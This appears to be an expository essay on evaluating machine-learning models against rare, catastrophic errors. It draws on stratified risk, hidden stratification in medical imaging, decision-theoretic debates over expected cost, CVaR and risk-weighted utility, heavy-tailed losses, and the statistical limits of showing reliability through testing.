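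Mislabelled data also reduce the advantage of learning the distributions together. For a single distribution, the learner still needs only about d/ε examples if the rate of wrong labels is moderate and bounded. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) proves that with k distributions the number of examples needed includes a term of k/ε², unless learning each distribution separately takes fewer. This is because the learner has to check whether the model's errors on each distribution come from the labels or from the model, and distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 25% plus ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

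### Severity classes in safety engineering

Engineers at dangerous plants have long separated some risks from others, but they sort them by consequence rather than by the kind of input that caused them. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the practice in American oil and gas. Assessors place each possible accident on a risk matrix, a grid of probability against consequence. They round each accident's annual probability to the nearest power of ten and group injuries into classes such as first aid, hospital treatment, long-term disability and death.

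For financial losses, the engineers may multiply probability by cost and look for the repairs that save the most per dollar. They don't usually treat safety risks this way. Each cell of the matrix has a colour, and a well-run company treats risks in the orange and red cells as unacceptable. It may tolerate an orange risk while it schedules repairs, but it may shut the whole plant because of a red one. The highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

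For accidents that could kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people, assessors use an extended risk matrix. They carry out longer studies, require several independent layers of protection, and do not start an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a death on site may be acceptable when the same chance of poisoning a nearby city is not. The essay puts human extinction from AI in the most severe class. For comparison, it cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly resolved to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10%, depending on the wording. The essay acknowledges that the survey figure is a total for a whole field, not an annual risk from one project.

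A severity limit differs from stratified risk because it applies to how often the accident happens, so it depends on how common hazards are. Suppose each hazard error kills one person and a clinic uses the model on 1,000 inputs a year. Model A then has about a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing a death, and Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which just meets the customary limit. At a billion inputs a year, Model B would cause about 100 deaths, which no company could call acceptable, even though its error rate on hazards would still be 1%.

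The extended matrix gives disasters extra weight only if its probability limits fall proportionally faster than the number of deaths rises. If the limit for one death is 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 in 10 million for an accident with 1,000 deaths would allow the same expected number of deaths. A stricter limit would treat one such accident as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The MIRI essay doesn't give the figures. Practice in one industry is weak evidence for what a rational rule would be, but it does show that large organisations can work with separate limits.

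### Strata that nobody has named

Measuring risk separately for each stratum assumes that someone has thought of the dangerous stratum and labelled it. The best-known evidence that people often haven't comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined models that looked excellent on average.

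One model checked chest X-rays for signs of 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung), for which its AUC was 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model missed and found that many showed no chest drain, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for those without one, the untreated patients whose lives were most at risk.

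The untreated cases made up a fifth of the pneumothorax images, so a hidden stratum need not be rare. In another test, with smaller hidden strata, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur and 90.0% of subtle ones, though the last figure is based on only 38 cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such strata:

- An expert can list the strata in advance and label the test data accordingly. This was how they found the weak spots in the hip fracture model, but it misses whatever the expert doesn't think of, and new treatments can make a list obsolete.
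- An auditor can examine the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. Rare strata are easy to overlook this way.
- A program can group the images by the features that the model itself has computed, and flag groups with many errors.

The third method had mixed results. On chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, which would have been a strong clue. On limb X-rays, the method barely separated the strata that a radiologist had already identified.

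An auditor would have a much harder time with the running example than with the chest X-rays. In a test of 100,000 inputs, Model A makes about 1,000 errors, but on average only 0.5 of them are on hazards, which is too few for even the most careful auditor to find a pattern.

Hidden strata remain difficult to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping images by recorded attributes cannot reveal a stratum that depends on something clinical records omit, such as a subtle difference in how a machine took the image. Grouping images by the model's own features can also fail, because training leads networks to disregard details that don't help with the task, and these may include the detail that defines the stratum. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for exposing hidden subgroups when such records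 are missing or incomplete. It is meant to be used before methods like group DRO, which need to be given the groups.

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) considers a developer who will be judged on one of many possible groups but doesn't know which. Its guarantees cover every group on a list at once, assuming that for each group, some candidate model makes no errors on that group. This reduces the need to guess which group will matter, but that group still has to be on the list. CVaR needs no list, though the upper bound it gives on a group's risk can be far above the actual risk.

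### Who draws the boundaries

Even when the hazards are known, the result depends on how the developer divides inputs into strata. Suppose the developer counts errors and puts hazards into a broader stratum of "unusual inputs" that covers 1% of all traffic, so that hazards make up only a thousandth of the stratum. Model A's error rate there is 1.05% and Model B's is 1.10%. Model A now has the lower worst-stratum risk, because averaging again hides its failures on half of all hazards. If an error on a hazard is instead given a cost of 100, Model B still has the lower risk in the same stratum, at 0.012 compared with 0.060 for Model A. Model B would lose this advantage only if the stratum were broadened to about half of all inputs. Setting the losses to the true costs therefore makes the result less sensitive to the boundaries between strata, which is a reason to combine it with stratification.

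Strata that are too fine cause the opposite problem. Worst-stratum risk equals the ordinary expected risk when all inputs share one stratum, and the worst-case risk when every input has its own. As the strata get finer, trivial ones start to determine the worst-stratum risk. Suppose one input in ten million is a postcode in an obsolete script, Model B errs on 60% of these inputs, and the developer gives them their own stratum. A new model that errs on 59% of them but makes twice as many routine errors as Model B would have a lower worst-stratum error rate. Over a billion inputs, it would avoid one error on these postcodes and add about 11 million routine errors.

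Error rates on small strata are also hard to measure. If a developer tests a model on 20 examples from each of 100 strata, and the true error rate is 5% in every stratum, there is an 80% chance that at least one will show an error rate of 20% or more. The smallest stratum in the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues had 56 of the 4,795 training examples. One model's accuracy on that stratum was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point lower on the largest stratum. The guarantee for group DRO in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) is likewise limited by the groups with the fewest examples.

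To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the training loss of each stratum, where n is the number of examples in the stratum and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added amount is eight times larger for a stratum with 56 examples than for one with 3,600. This is sensible if the small stratum contains hazards, but it also gives even more influence to a small stratum of obsolete postcodes.

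A stratum may also have a high error rate because its inputs are inherently ambiguous. If no model can get below a 30% error rate on blurred scans, a model may err on nearly 30% of clear scans without raising its worst-stratum risk. A developer can instead compare the model's error rate in each stratum with the lowest rate any model could achieve there. Hanashiro and colleagues study this stricter standard and prove that meeting it takes even more data, because the learner does not know the lowest achievable error rates in advance.

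But an avoidable error on an obsolete postcode would still count as much as one on a hazard. To treat them differently, the developer has to give each stratum its own weight or limit, as the engineers do with their severity classes. Someone must choose these by judging how bad each kind of error is.

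## Does expected cost undervalue catastrophes in principle?

Defenders of expected cost argue that once someone has judged how bad each kind of error is, there is no need for limits, strata or special treatment of the tail. A disaster with probability p and cost C adds pC to the expected cost, so a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 50 million counts as much as a certain cost of 50. The disaster's weight is reduced only because it is unlikely, and a disaster that probably won't happen should count for less than one that certainly will.

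Critics dispute on several grounds whether expected cost weighs remote disasters correctly. Some argue that it gives them too little weight, while others argue that it gives them far too much.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

The best-known proof that expected utility neglects catastrophes is in Chichilnisky (2000), *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*. She considers lotteries that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as each possible average temperature of the planet. A ranking of lotteries is "insensitive to small-probability events" if, whenever it places x above y, there is some probability ε > 0 such that x stays above y however one changes the outcomes of x and y in states with a total probability below ε.

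Her proof that expected utility is insensitive assumes that utility is bounded, as economists often do. If no outcome can cost more than M, changing what happens in states with total probability ε shifts the difference between two expected costs by at most 2Mε, so a larger difference can't change sign. In the running example, where a hazard error costs 100 and no outcome costs more, the two models' expected costs differ by about 0.00051 per input. Model A therefore still has the lower expected cost whatever happens in states with a total probability below 2.5 in a million.

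The threshold, however, depends on the two lotteries and on M. If some costs could reach a million, the threshold would fall to about 2.5 in ten billion. If two options are otherwise equally good, an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster is enough to make one of them worse. So however rare an event is, it can still decide some comparisons. Chichilnisky has proved that a sufficiently rare event with a limited cost cannot outweigh a given advantage elsewhere, which a defender of pC would already accept.

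She proposes three axioms for a better criterion:

- Continuity: the value of a lottery is a linear, continuous function of the utilities it offers, so a change that is small in every state changes the value only slightly.
- Sensitivity to low-probability events: the ranking is not insensitive in the sense just defined.
- Sensitivity to large-probability events: the ranking does not ignore likely states and depend only on remote ones.

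Chichilnisky writes that expected utility fails both of the sensitivity axioms, but her proof needs only the low-probability one to exclude it, and expected utility clearly does respond to likely events. She shows that any ranking that satisfies all three axioms has the form

W(x) = λ E[u(x)] + (1 − λ) Φ(u(x)), with λ between 0 and 1

The first term is expected utility. Φ is a "purely finitely additive measure", which gives no weight to any bounded set of states. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Φ can be the limit of utility as the state number goes to infinity. Chichilnisky interprets the Φ term as a desire to avoid catastrophe.

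But Φ gives no weight to any catastrophe we could identify. Model A makes a hazard error on 5 inputs in a million. If those errors occupy a bounded set of states, raising their cost from 100 to a billion would change W only through the expected utility. Φ would add weight only to events rarer than any event with a definite probability.

Her practical example doesn't seem to need Φ either. An electricity company such as Con Edison in New York wants to maximise expected output and minimise the probability of a blackout. If the company gives a blackout a fixed penalty k, blackouts add k times their probability to the total, so the company is still minimising an expected cost.

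Chichilnisky also points out that if the United States lost all its irrigation water and all its agricultural produce, its gross domestic product would fall by at most 2.5%. This calculation assumes that the loss has happened, so the low figure can't come from undervaluing the loss's probability. It comes from using the market price of food, which is a poor measure of what food is worth to people who have none, and the remedy is a better estimate of the cost, C.

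There is some evidence that people treat catastrophes differently. In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) report that introducing a catastrophic outcome into a lottery led some subjects to focus on it excessively. This helps explain how frightened people choose, but it gives others little reason to choose the same way.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

A more serious objection is that a rational person can accept the costs and probabilities without having to multiply them. In rank-dependent theories, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. Buchak (2017) lists John Quiggin's anticipated utility (1982) and Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) among them. Her own version is risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in a 2013 book.

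Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* motivates its argument with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences in the same way, with a utility function on which the second $50 adds less than the first. That describes Alice correctly, but it misdescribes Bob if utility measures how much he wants the money.

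Suppose a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. If this explanation is right, they refuse because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin shows that they must then also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, though hardly anyone is that cautious.

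Buchak separates the two motives with a risk function r, which rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ that has probability p, the value is

u(x₁) + r(p) [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The person starts with the value of the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p², a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth only 25. With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the probability of reaching at least that step.

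CVaR fits this pattern if utility is the negative of the loss and r stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − α, then rises linearly to 1. Only outcomes in the worst share α then affect the value. Buchak's formal theory requires r to rise throughout, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, so CVaR is strictly a limiting case. The flat stretch is also why Model C's millions of extra routine errors did not affect its CVaR. An equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR has no flat stretch, so it meets the requirement.

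Rank-dependent theories can also accommodate choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, whatever the utility function. If u($0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.1 u($5m) is more than 0.11 u($1m), and the second implies that it is less. With r(p) = p², a rank-dependent theory allows both as long as the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million.

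Risk aversion in this sense does not automatically favour the safer model in the running example. For someone with r(p) = p², who values that coin flip at half its average, Model B becomes the better choice when a hazard error costs more than about 202 routine ones, compared with 204 under expected cost. The threshold barely moves because nearly all the errors of both models fall within the worst 1.1% of cases, where the risk function is almost a straight line with slope 2, so it roughly doubles the weight of routine and hazard errors alike. To change the choice when a hazard error costs 100 routine ones, the risk function would have to bend sharply inside the tail, as it does for CVaR at α = 0.1%.

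Buchak argues that a range of attitudes to risk is rationally permissible, including expected utility, which is the case where r(p) = p. If she is right, neither a developer who minimises expected cost nor a colleague who gives more weight to the tail has made a mistake.

### What it costs to leave expected utility

Anyone who adopts a rank-dependent measure has to give up the independence axiom. To see why with CVaR at α = 10%, consider a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 40% chance of losing 10. In a second version of the choice, the person faces the option they picked only 5% of the time and otherwise loses nothing.

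| | Sure loss | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 10% | 5 | 10 |
| Expected loss after dilution | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CVaR after dilution | 2.5 | 2 |

Someone who minimises CVaR chooses the sure loss before the dilution and the gamble after it. This violates independence, because the dilution adds the same 95% chance of no loss to both options and so gives no reason to switch. Someone who minimises expected loss chooses the gamble both times.

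The reversal happens because the dilution changes what is in the tail. Before the dilution, the worst 10% of the gamble's cases are all losses of 10. Afterwards, losses make up only 5% of cases for the sure loss and 2% for the gamble, so the worst 10% includes every loss and the CVaR equals the expected loss divided by 0.1. A developer could produce the same reversal between two models by adding 19 easy inputs, which both models get right, for every hard input in a test set.

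Whether this is irrational depends on what happens when the person can choose again. Suppose she holds the diluted sure loss and can pay 0.1 to swap it for the diluted gamble. She pays, because 2.1 is less than 2.5. If the 5% chance comes up, she faces a 40% chance of losing 10 and pays another 0.1 to swap back to the sure loss, because 5.1 is less than 10. She has lost 5.2, when she would have lost 5 by never swapping. If it does not come up, she has lost 0.1 instead of nothing. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, makes the general point that such preferences can lead people to a dominated strategy, one that leaves them worse off than some available alternative in every state of the world.

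In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends two ways of avoiding the trap. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second swap and refuses to pay for the first. A resolute chooser pays once, keeps the gamble and sticks to the plan. Buchak argues that either policy makes the person's behaviour over time rational, though Briggs disputes this for the sophisticated one. Both policies have drawbacks: the sophisticated chooser ends up with a CVaR of 2.5 when 2.1, including the swap fee, was available, and the resolute chooser may have to accept a 40% chance of losing 10 while preferring a sure loss of 5. The objection matters little for a developer who chooses a model once and can't revise the choice, but it matters more for an operator who reconsiders whenever conditions change.

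Briggs also objects that risk weighting makes the value of one branch of a plan depend on everything else that might happen. Under expected cost, an engineer can calculate that value once and use it wherever the branch appears.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) take a similar point further. They argue that because risk-weighted utility depends on how one divides up the outcomes, a person should apply it only to a complete description of everything that could matter to them. A full description of winning $1 million includes all the other uncertainties in the winner's life, and once Buchak's theory includes them, it has trouble accounting for the Allais choices that helped to motivate it. Buchak offered two replies, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2019) raises further problems for both. A hospital that uses CVaR must likewise decide whether the worst 1% means the worst 1% of one device's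 readings or of everything that happens in the building.

Some defenders of expected utility prefer to treat a person's attitude to risk as part of the outcomes. If taking a chance is unpleasant in itself, they can add that unpleasantness to the cost. Buchak examines a version by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which each outcome gets a new utility that reflects its place in the gamble. In one example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 receive new values of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but the new values become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the outcomes in a different order. Buchak concludes, convincingly, that these numbers don't correspond to anything recognisable in the person's preferences. Nor can they serve as the costs of individual errors,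 because each value depends on the other outcomes in the gamble.

Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighted values are bad estimates. For example, someone might be able to bet on heads, bet on tails or take 50 without betting, where each bet pays 100 or nothing. All three options have an expected utility of 50. With r(p) = p², each bet has a risk-weighted value of 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utilities and 6,250 for the risk-weighted values. Buchak replies that only the set of estimates is dominated, and nobody has chosen a worse act. She also notes that the result depends on a measure that penalises large errors more than proportionally. The absolute errors add up to 100 for both sets of estimates. The argument also assumes that the value someone puts on a bet is meant to predict its outcome, which a cautious person could deny.

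### Few uses and unknown probabilities

Varshney takes an engineering perspective and defines safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, such as not knowing how common hazards are. On this definition, a developer who minimises expected risk must also minimise epistemic uncertainty to achieve safety.

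He concludes from his objection about short deployments that a diagnostic model's maximum error matters more than its average if doctors will use it on only a handful of patients. The argument from the axioms still supports using the average there, and the number of uses depends on whether we count one hospital's patients or those of every hospital the manufacturer supplies. A hospital with 20 patients a year may never see a hazard, but a manufacturer that supplies 5,000 such hospitals has 100,000 patients a year and should expect about one hazard a year.

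His point about unknown probabilities is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we strictly know probabilities only in textbook cases such as fair dice, and that treating them as known elsewhere is a simplification. It describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these chances gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but one fire or maintenance mistake could disable them together. If the chance of such a shared cause is even 1 in 10,000, the calculated figure is too low by a factor of 100,000.

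An expected-cost calculation can include this kind of doubt. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks hazards are probably one input in a million but allows a 10% chance that they are one in 1,000. The average, weighted by her confidence in each rate, is about one in 10,000, a hundred times her best guess. With the cost of a hazard error set at 100, Model A's expected cost is then 0.0150 per input and Model B's is 0.0111, so she should choose Model B. If she had dropped the uncertainty and used only her best guess, she would have wrongly chosen Model A.

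This answer requires the developer to assign a probability to each possible hazard rate. Some decision theorists think a rational person can always do so. Varshney distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and his alternative resembles the engineer's practice of building a bridge to carry two or three times the expected load. Under his approach, the developer compares each model's risk with the lowest risk achievable at every hazard rate she considers possible. She then picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the rate is between one in a million and one in 1,000 and Models A and B are her only options, Model A can fall short by up to 0.048 per input and Model B by less than 0.001, so she picks Model B.

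That is a sensible way to choose when the range is all anyone knows, but it does not show that expected cost undervalues catastrophes. The true probability of a disaster may be higher or lower than the best guess, and a developer whose guess is too high gives the disaster too much weight.

### When tiny probabilities take over

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas worry about the opposite error. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces their probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worthwhile. The holder makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, because the final ticket, for 10^50,000 years, had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

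They prove that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff with that probability is better.
- Timidity: sometimes a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

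A similar trilemma applies to losses. A reckless person would accept the certainty of many years of suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no limit and timid if it has one.

If costs have no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous cost could decide which model is better in the running example. Suppose somebody claims that every routine error has a 1-in-10¹⁵ chance of starting a disaster with a cost of 10²⁰. That adds 100,000 to the expected cost of a routine error, which makes it a thousand times worse than a hazard error, so Model A has the lower expected cost because it makes fewer routine errors. If somebody else claims that each hazard error has the same chance of causing a disaster with a cost of 10²⁵, Model B does instead. The choice of model would then depend entirely on probabilities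 too small for any test to check.

Risk aversion does not by itself limit how much an unlikely payoff can be worth. Beckstead and Thomas note that in Buchak's theory a payoff y with probability p is worth r(p)u(y), where r is the risk function and u is the utility function. This value can still grow without limit if u can. Risk aversion also gives unlikely disasters more influence, because someone with r(p) = p² gives a small probability of a loss about twice its ordinary weight.

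Bradley Monton and others propose ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. Beckstead and Thomas regard the usual version as fatally flawed, because the result depends on how finely outcomes are divided. With a threshold of one in a million, for example, Model A's hazard errors count, since their probability is 5 in a million. But if the same errors are divided into ten equally common types, each type has a probability of 0.5 in a million, so none of them counts.

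Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores the best and worst tails of the distribution except to break ties, whatever outcomes those tails contain. This is nearly the reverse of CVaR, which averages the outcomes in the worst tail. Both are forms of rank-dependent weighting, so adopting that framework doesn't settle whether to give the tail more weight or less. They also reject tail discounting, because it leads to especially extreme timidity.

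The remaining option is to limit the costs themselves. They find this especially implausible for suffering, since an additional year of bad life does not seem less bad when there have already been many others. A limit also makes the importance of a disaster depend on events that nobody's choice can affect. Suppose the cost of n deaths is 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000)), which never exceeds a million. The first 1,000 deaths cost about 1,000. If 5 million people have already died, perhaps long ago and far away, another 1,000 deaths cost about 7.

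### Two complaints about one scale

Chichilnisky's complaint and the complaint about tiny probabilities can't both apply to the same scale of costs. Suppose one option is better than another by g, ignoring a possible disaster, and choosing it adds a probability p of a disaster with cost C. The disaster reverses the choice only if pC is greater than g. If no cost can exceed M, a disaster with probability below g/M can never reverse the choice, and critics call expected utility insensitive. Critics say that tiny probabilities dominate when costs have no limit, because a large enough C can then reverse the choice for any p above zero.

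In *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, Buchholz and Schymura (2012) find that the weight expected utility theory gives to catastrophes, in problems such as climate policy, depends on the assumed degree of risk aversion. With a plausible degree, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation of a project even if its probability is negligible, which they call "tyranny". With a low degree, the catastrophe loses all influence as its probability approaches zero, which they call "negligence". In the utility functions that economists use most often, strong risk aversion makes utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, while weak risk aversion keeps it above a finite lower bound.

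Buchholz and Schymura consider both results ethically unacceptable and blame expected utility theory. But changing the theory may not help. They concede in an earlier version (2010) that most of the alternatives aim to give catastrophes more attention and might make the tyranny worse. It seems better to examine the utility function. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives the conditions a utility function must meet for expected utility to stay finite even when extreme losses are fairly likely.

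A developer can do something similar by naming the largest cost she finds credible. If that cost equals 10 billion routine errors, only a disaster with a probability above about 5 in 100 trillion per input could overturn Model A's advantage of 0.00051. She and her colleagues may still disagree about whether 10 billion is the right ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that the badness of suffering has no ceiling, and anyone who holds that view will need another way to handle the tiny probabilities.

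## What a finite sample shows about rare failures

So far, the models' error rates in the running example were given. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a test, and a test of ordinary size will usually make a rare failure look rarer than it is, even if the estimation method is sound.

### Right on average, usually too low

Suppose the developer tests Model A on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that none of them is a hazard is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or 90%. Model A gets half of all hazards right, so the chance that the test shows no hazard error is higher still, at 95%. With a cost of 100 for each hazard error, the possible results are:

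| Hazard errors in the test | Chance | Estimated hazard cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.01 |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | 0.02 or more |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the true figure of 0.0005, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But 95 developers out of 100 would get an estimate of zero, and the other five would get one at least 20 times too high.

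If a hazard error carries a loss of a million, Model A's expected loss is 45 times Model B's. Yet in about seven tests out of ten, Model A would make no hazard errors and fewer routine errors than Model B, so the test would favor the model with the higher expected loss. In a test of a million inputs, Model A would make at least one hazard error more than 99% of the time.

### When a few errors carry most of the cost

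Larger samples help less when hazard errors differ greatly in the loss they cause. Suppose 90% of them cause a loss of 100, 9% a loss of 1,000, 0.9% a loss of 10,000, 0.09% a loss of 100,000 and the remaining 0.01% a loss of a million. The mean loss per hazard error is 460, of which errors with losses of at least 100,000 contribute 190. A sample of 100 hazard errors has a 90% chance of containing none of these large errors, and Model A would need about 20 million random inputs to make 100 hazard errors.

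A distribution like this, in which rare, enormous values make up much of the total, has a heavy tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found one in the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They modelled the largest tolls with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x deaths falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). The tail gets heavier as ξ rises, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. They estimated ξ at 1.62.

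An epidemic's death toll cannot exceed the world population, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the data to move the ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths to infinity, fitted the power law to epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and converted the result back. This gave a mean of 7 million deaths, over 40% above the sample mean. For deaths in war, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports a corrected mean almost three times the sample mean when the analysis includes smaller conflicts.

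The 7 million is a rough figure. Only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold, and the standard error of ξ was 0.52, so values below 1 are also compatible with the data. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) proposes a truncated log-normal distribution instead, whose tail is heavy but does not follow a power law. The sample mean can easily be too low under either model, though the size of the correction depends on which one is right.

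Cirillo and Taleb conclude that people managing such risks should not rely on expected averages, and Taleb (2020) repeats the advice in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. But their figure of 7 million is also an expected value, estimated better than by the sample average. They have shown that averaging past losses is a poor way to estimate an expected loss with a heavy tail, which a defender of expected cost can accept while using the corrected figure. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, combines the two positions. She bases decisions on expected utility, but insists that the calculation include extreme outcomes even if their probabilities look small, and that anyone who leaves out a rare disaster say so.

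### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures does put a limit on the failure rate. If each input independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of n inputs without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at the customary 95% level of confidence, is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would show no failures.

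A clean test of 10,000 random inputs therefore puts an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of hazard errors. Since hazards make up only 1 in 100,000 inputs, a model that failed on all of them would still be 30 times below that bound, so the test gives the developer no useful information about hazards.

People often conclude far more than this from the absence of a disaster. Paté-Cornell describes the BP oil well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. After several near misses, the crew still hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

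### Testing on hazards alone

A developer who can collect hazards directly needs far fewer inputs than one who samples at random. If the model makes no errors on 299 hazards, the 95% upper limit on its hazard error rate is 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. A random sample would need about 30 million inputs to contain that many hazards, 100,000 times as many, because only one input in 100,000 is a hazard.

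Model A would probably fail even a short test of this kind, since it would make at least one error on five hazards 97% of the time. Model B's true error rate is exactly 1%, so it has only a 5% chance of passing the full test, which requires no errors on 299 hazards. A model with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about three times in four. The developer could instead allow one error in about 470 hazards, or two in about 630, without weakening the limit.

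An error rate of 1% on hazards may still be too high, since it would mean about 100 such errors in a billion inputs. A 99% chance of having none would require a rate below one in a million. To show that the rate is that low, the developer would need to test 3 million hazards without an error, and random sampling would take 300 billion inputs to find that many.

Sampling within a stratum depends on several assumptions:

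- Somebody has identified the hazards, as stratified risk always requires.
- The test hazards are a random sample of those the model will meet in use. Hazards that a developer invents, or takes from a textbook, may be easier or more obvious.
- The cases are independent. Three hundred slight variations on five cases may provide little more evidence than the five.
- To turn the limit into an overall risk, the developer must also know how common hazards are. If they are ten times as common as she thinks, so are hazard errors.

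Importance sampling relaxes the second assumption by correcting for known differences between the test sample and actual use.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced these limits long before machine learning was widespread. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

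Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Testing ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

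These times depend on how many inputs the system receives. If it received only one a month, and an engineer could test ten a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. Butler and Finelli exclude such cases because a flight-control system needs at least ten inputs a second. A diagnostic model that reads a few scans an hour could be tested in less time, provided someone can check its answers quickly.

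Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record should give someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. Under their model of ignorance, after a time t₀ without failure the chance of lasting a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. In the running example, a system that had handled 299 hazards without an error would have about a 95% chance of handling the next 15 correctly, but only a 3% chance of correctly handling all 10,000 hazards in a billion inputs.

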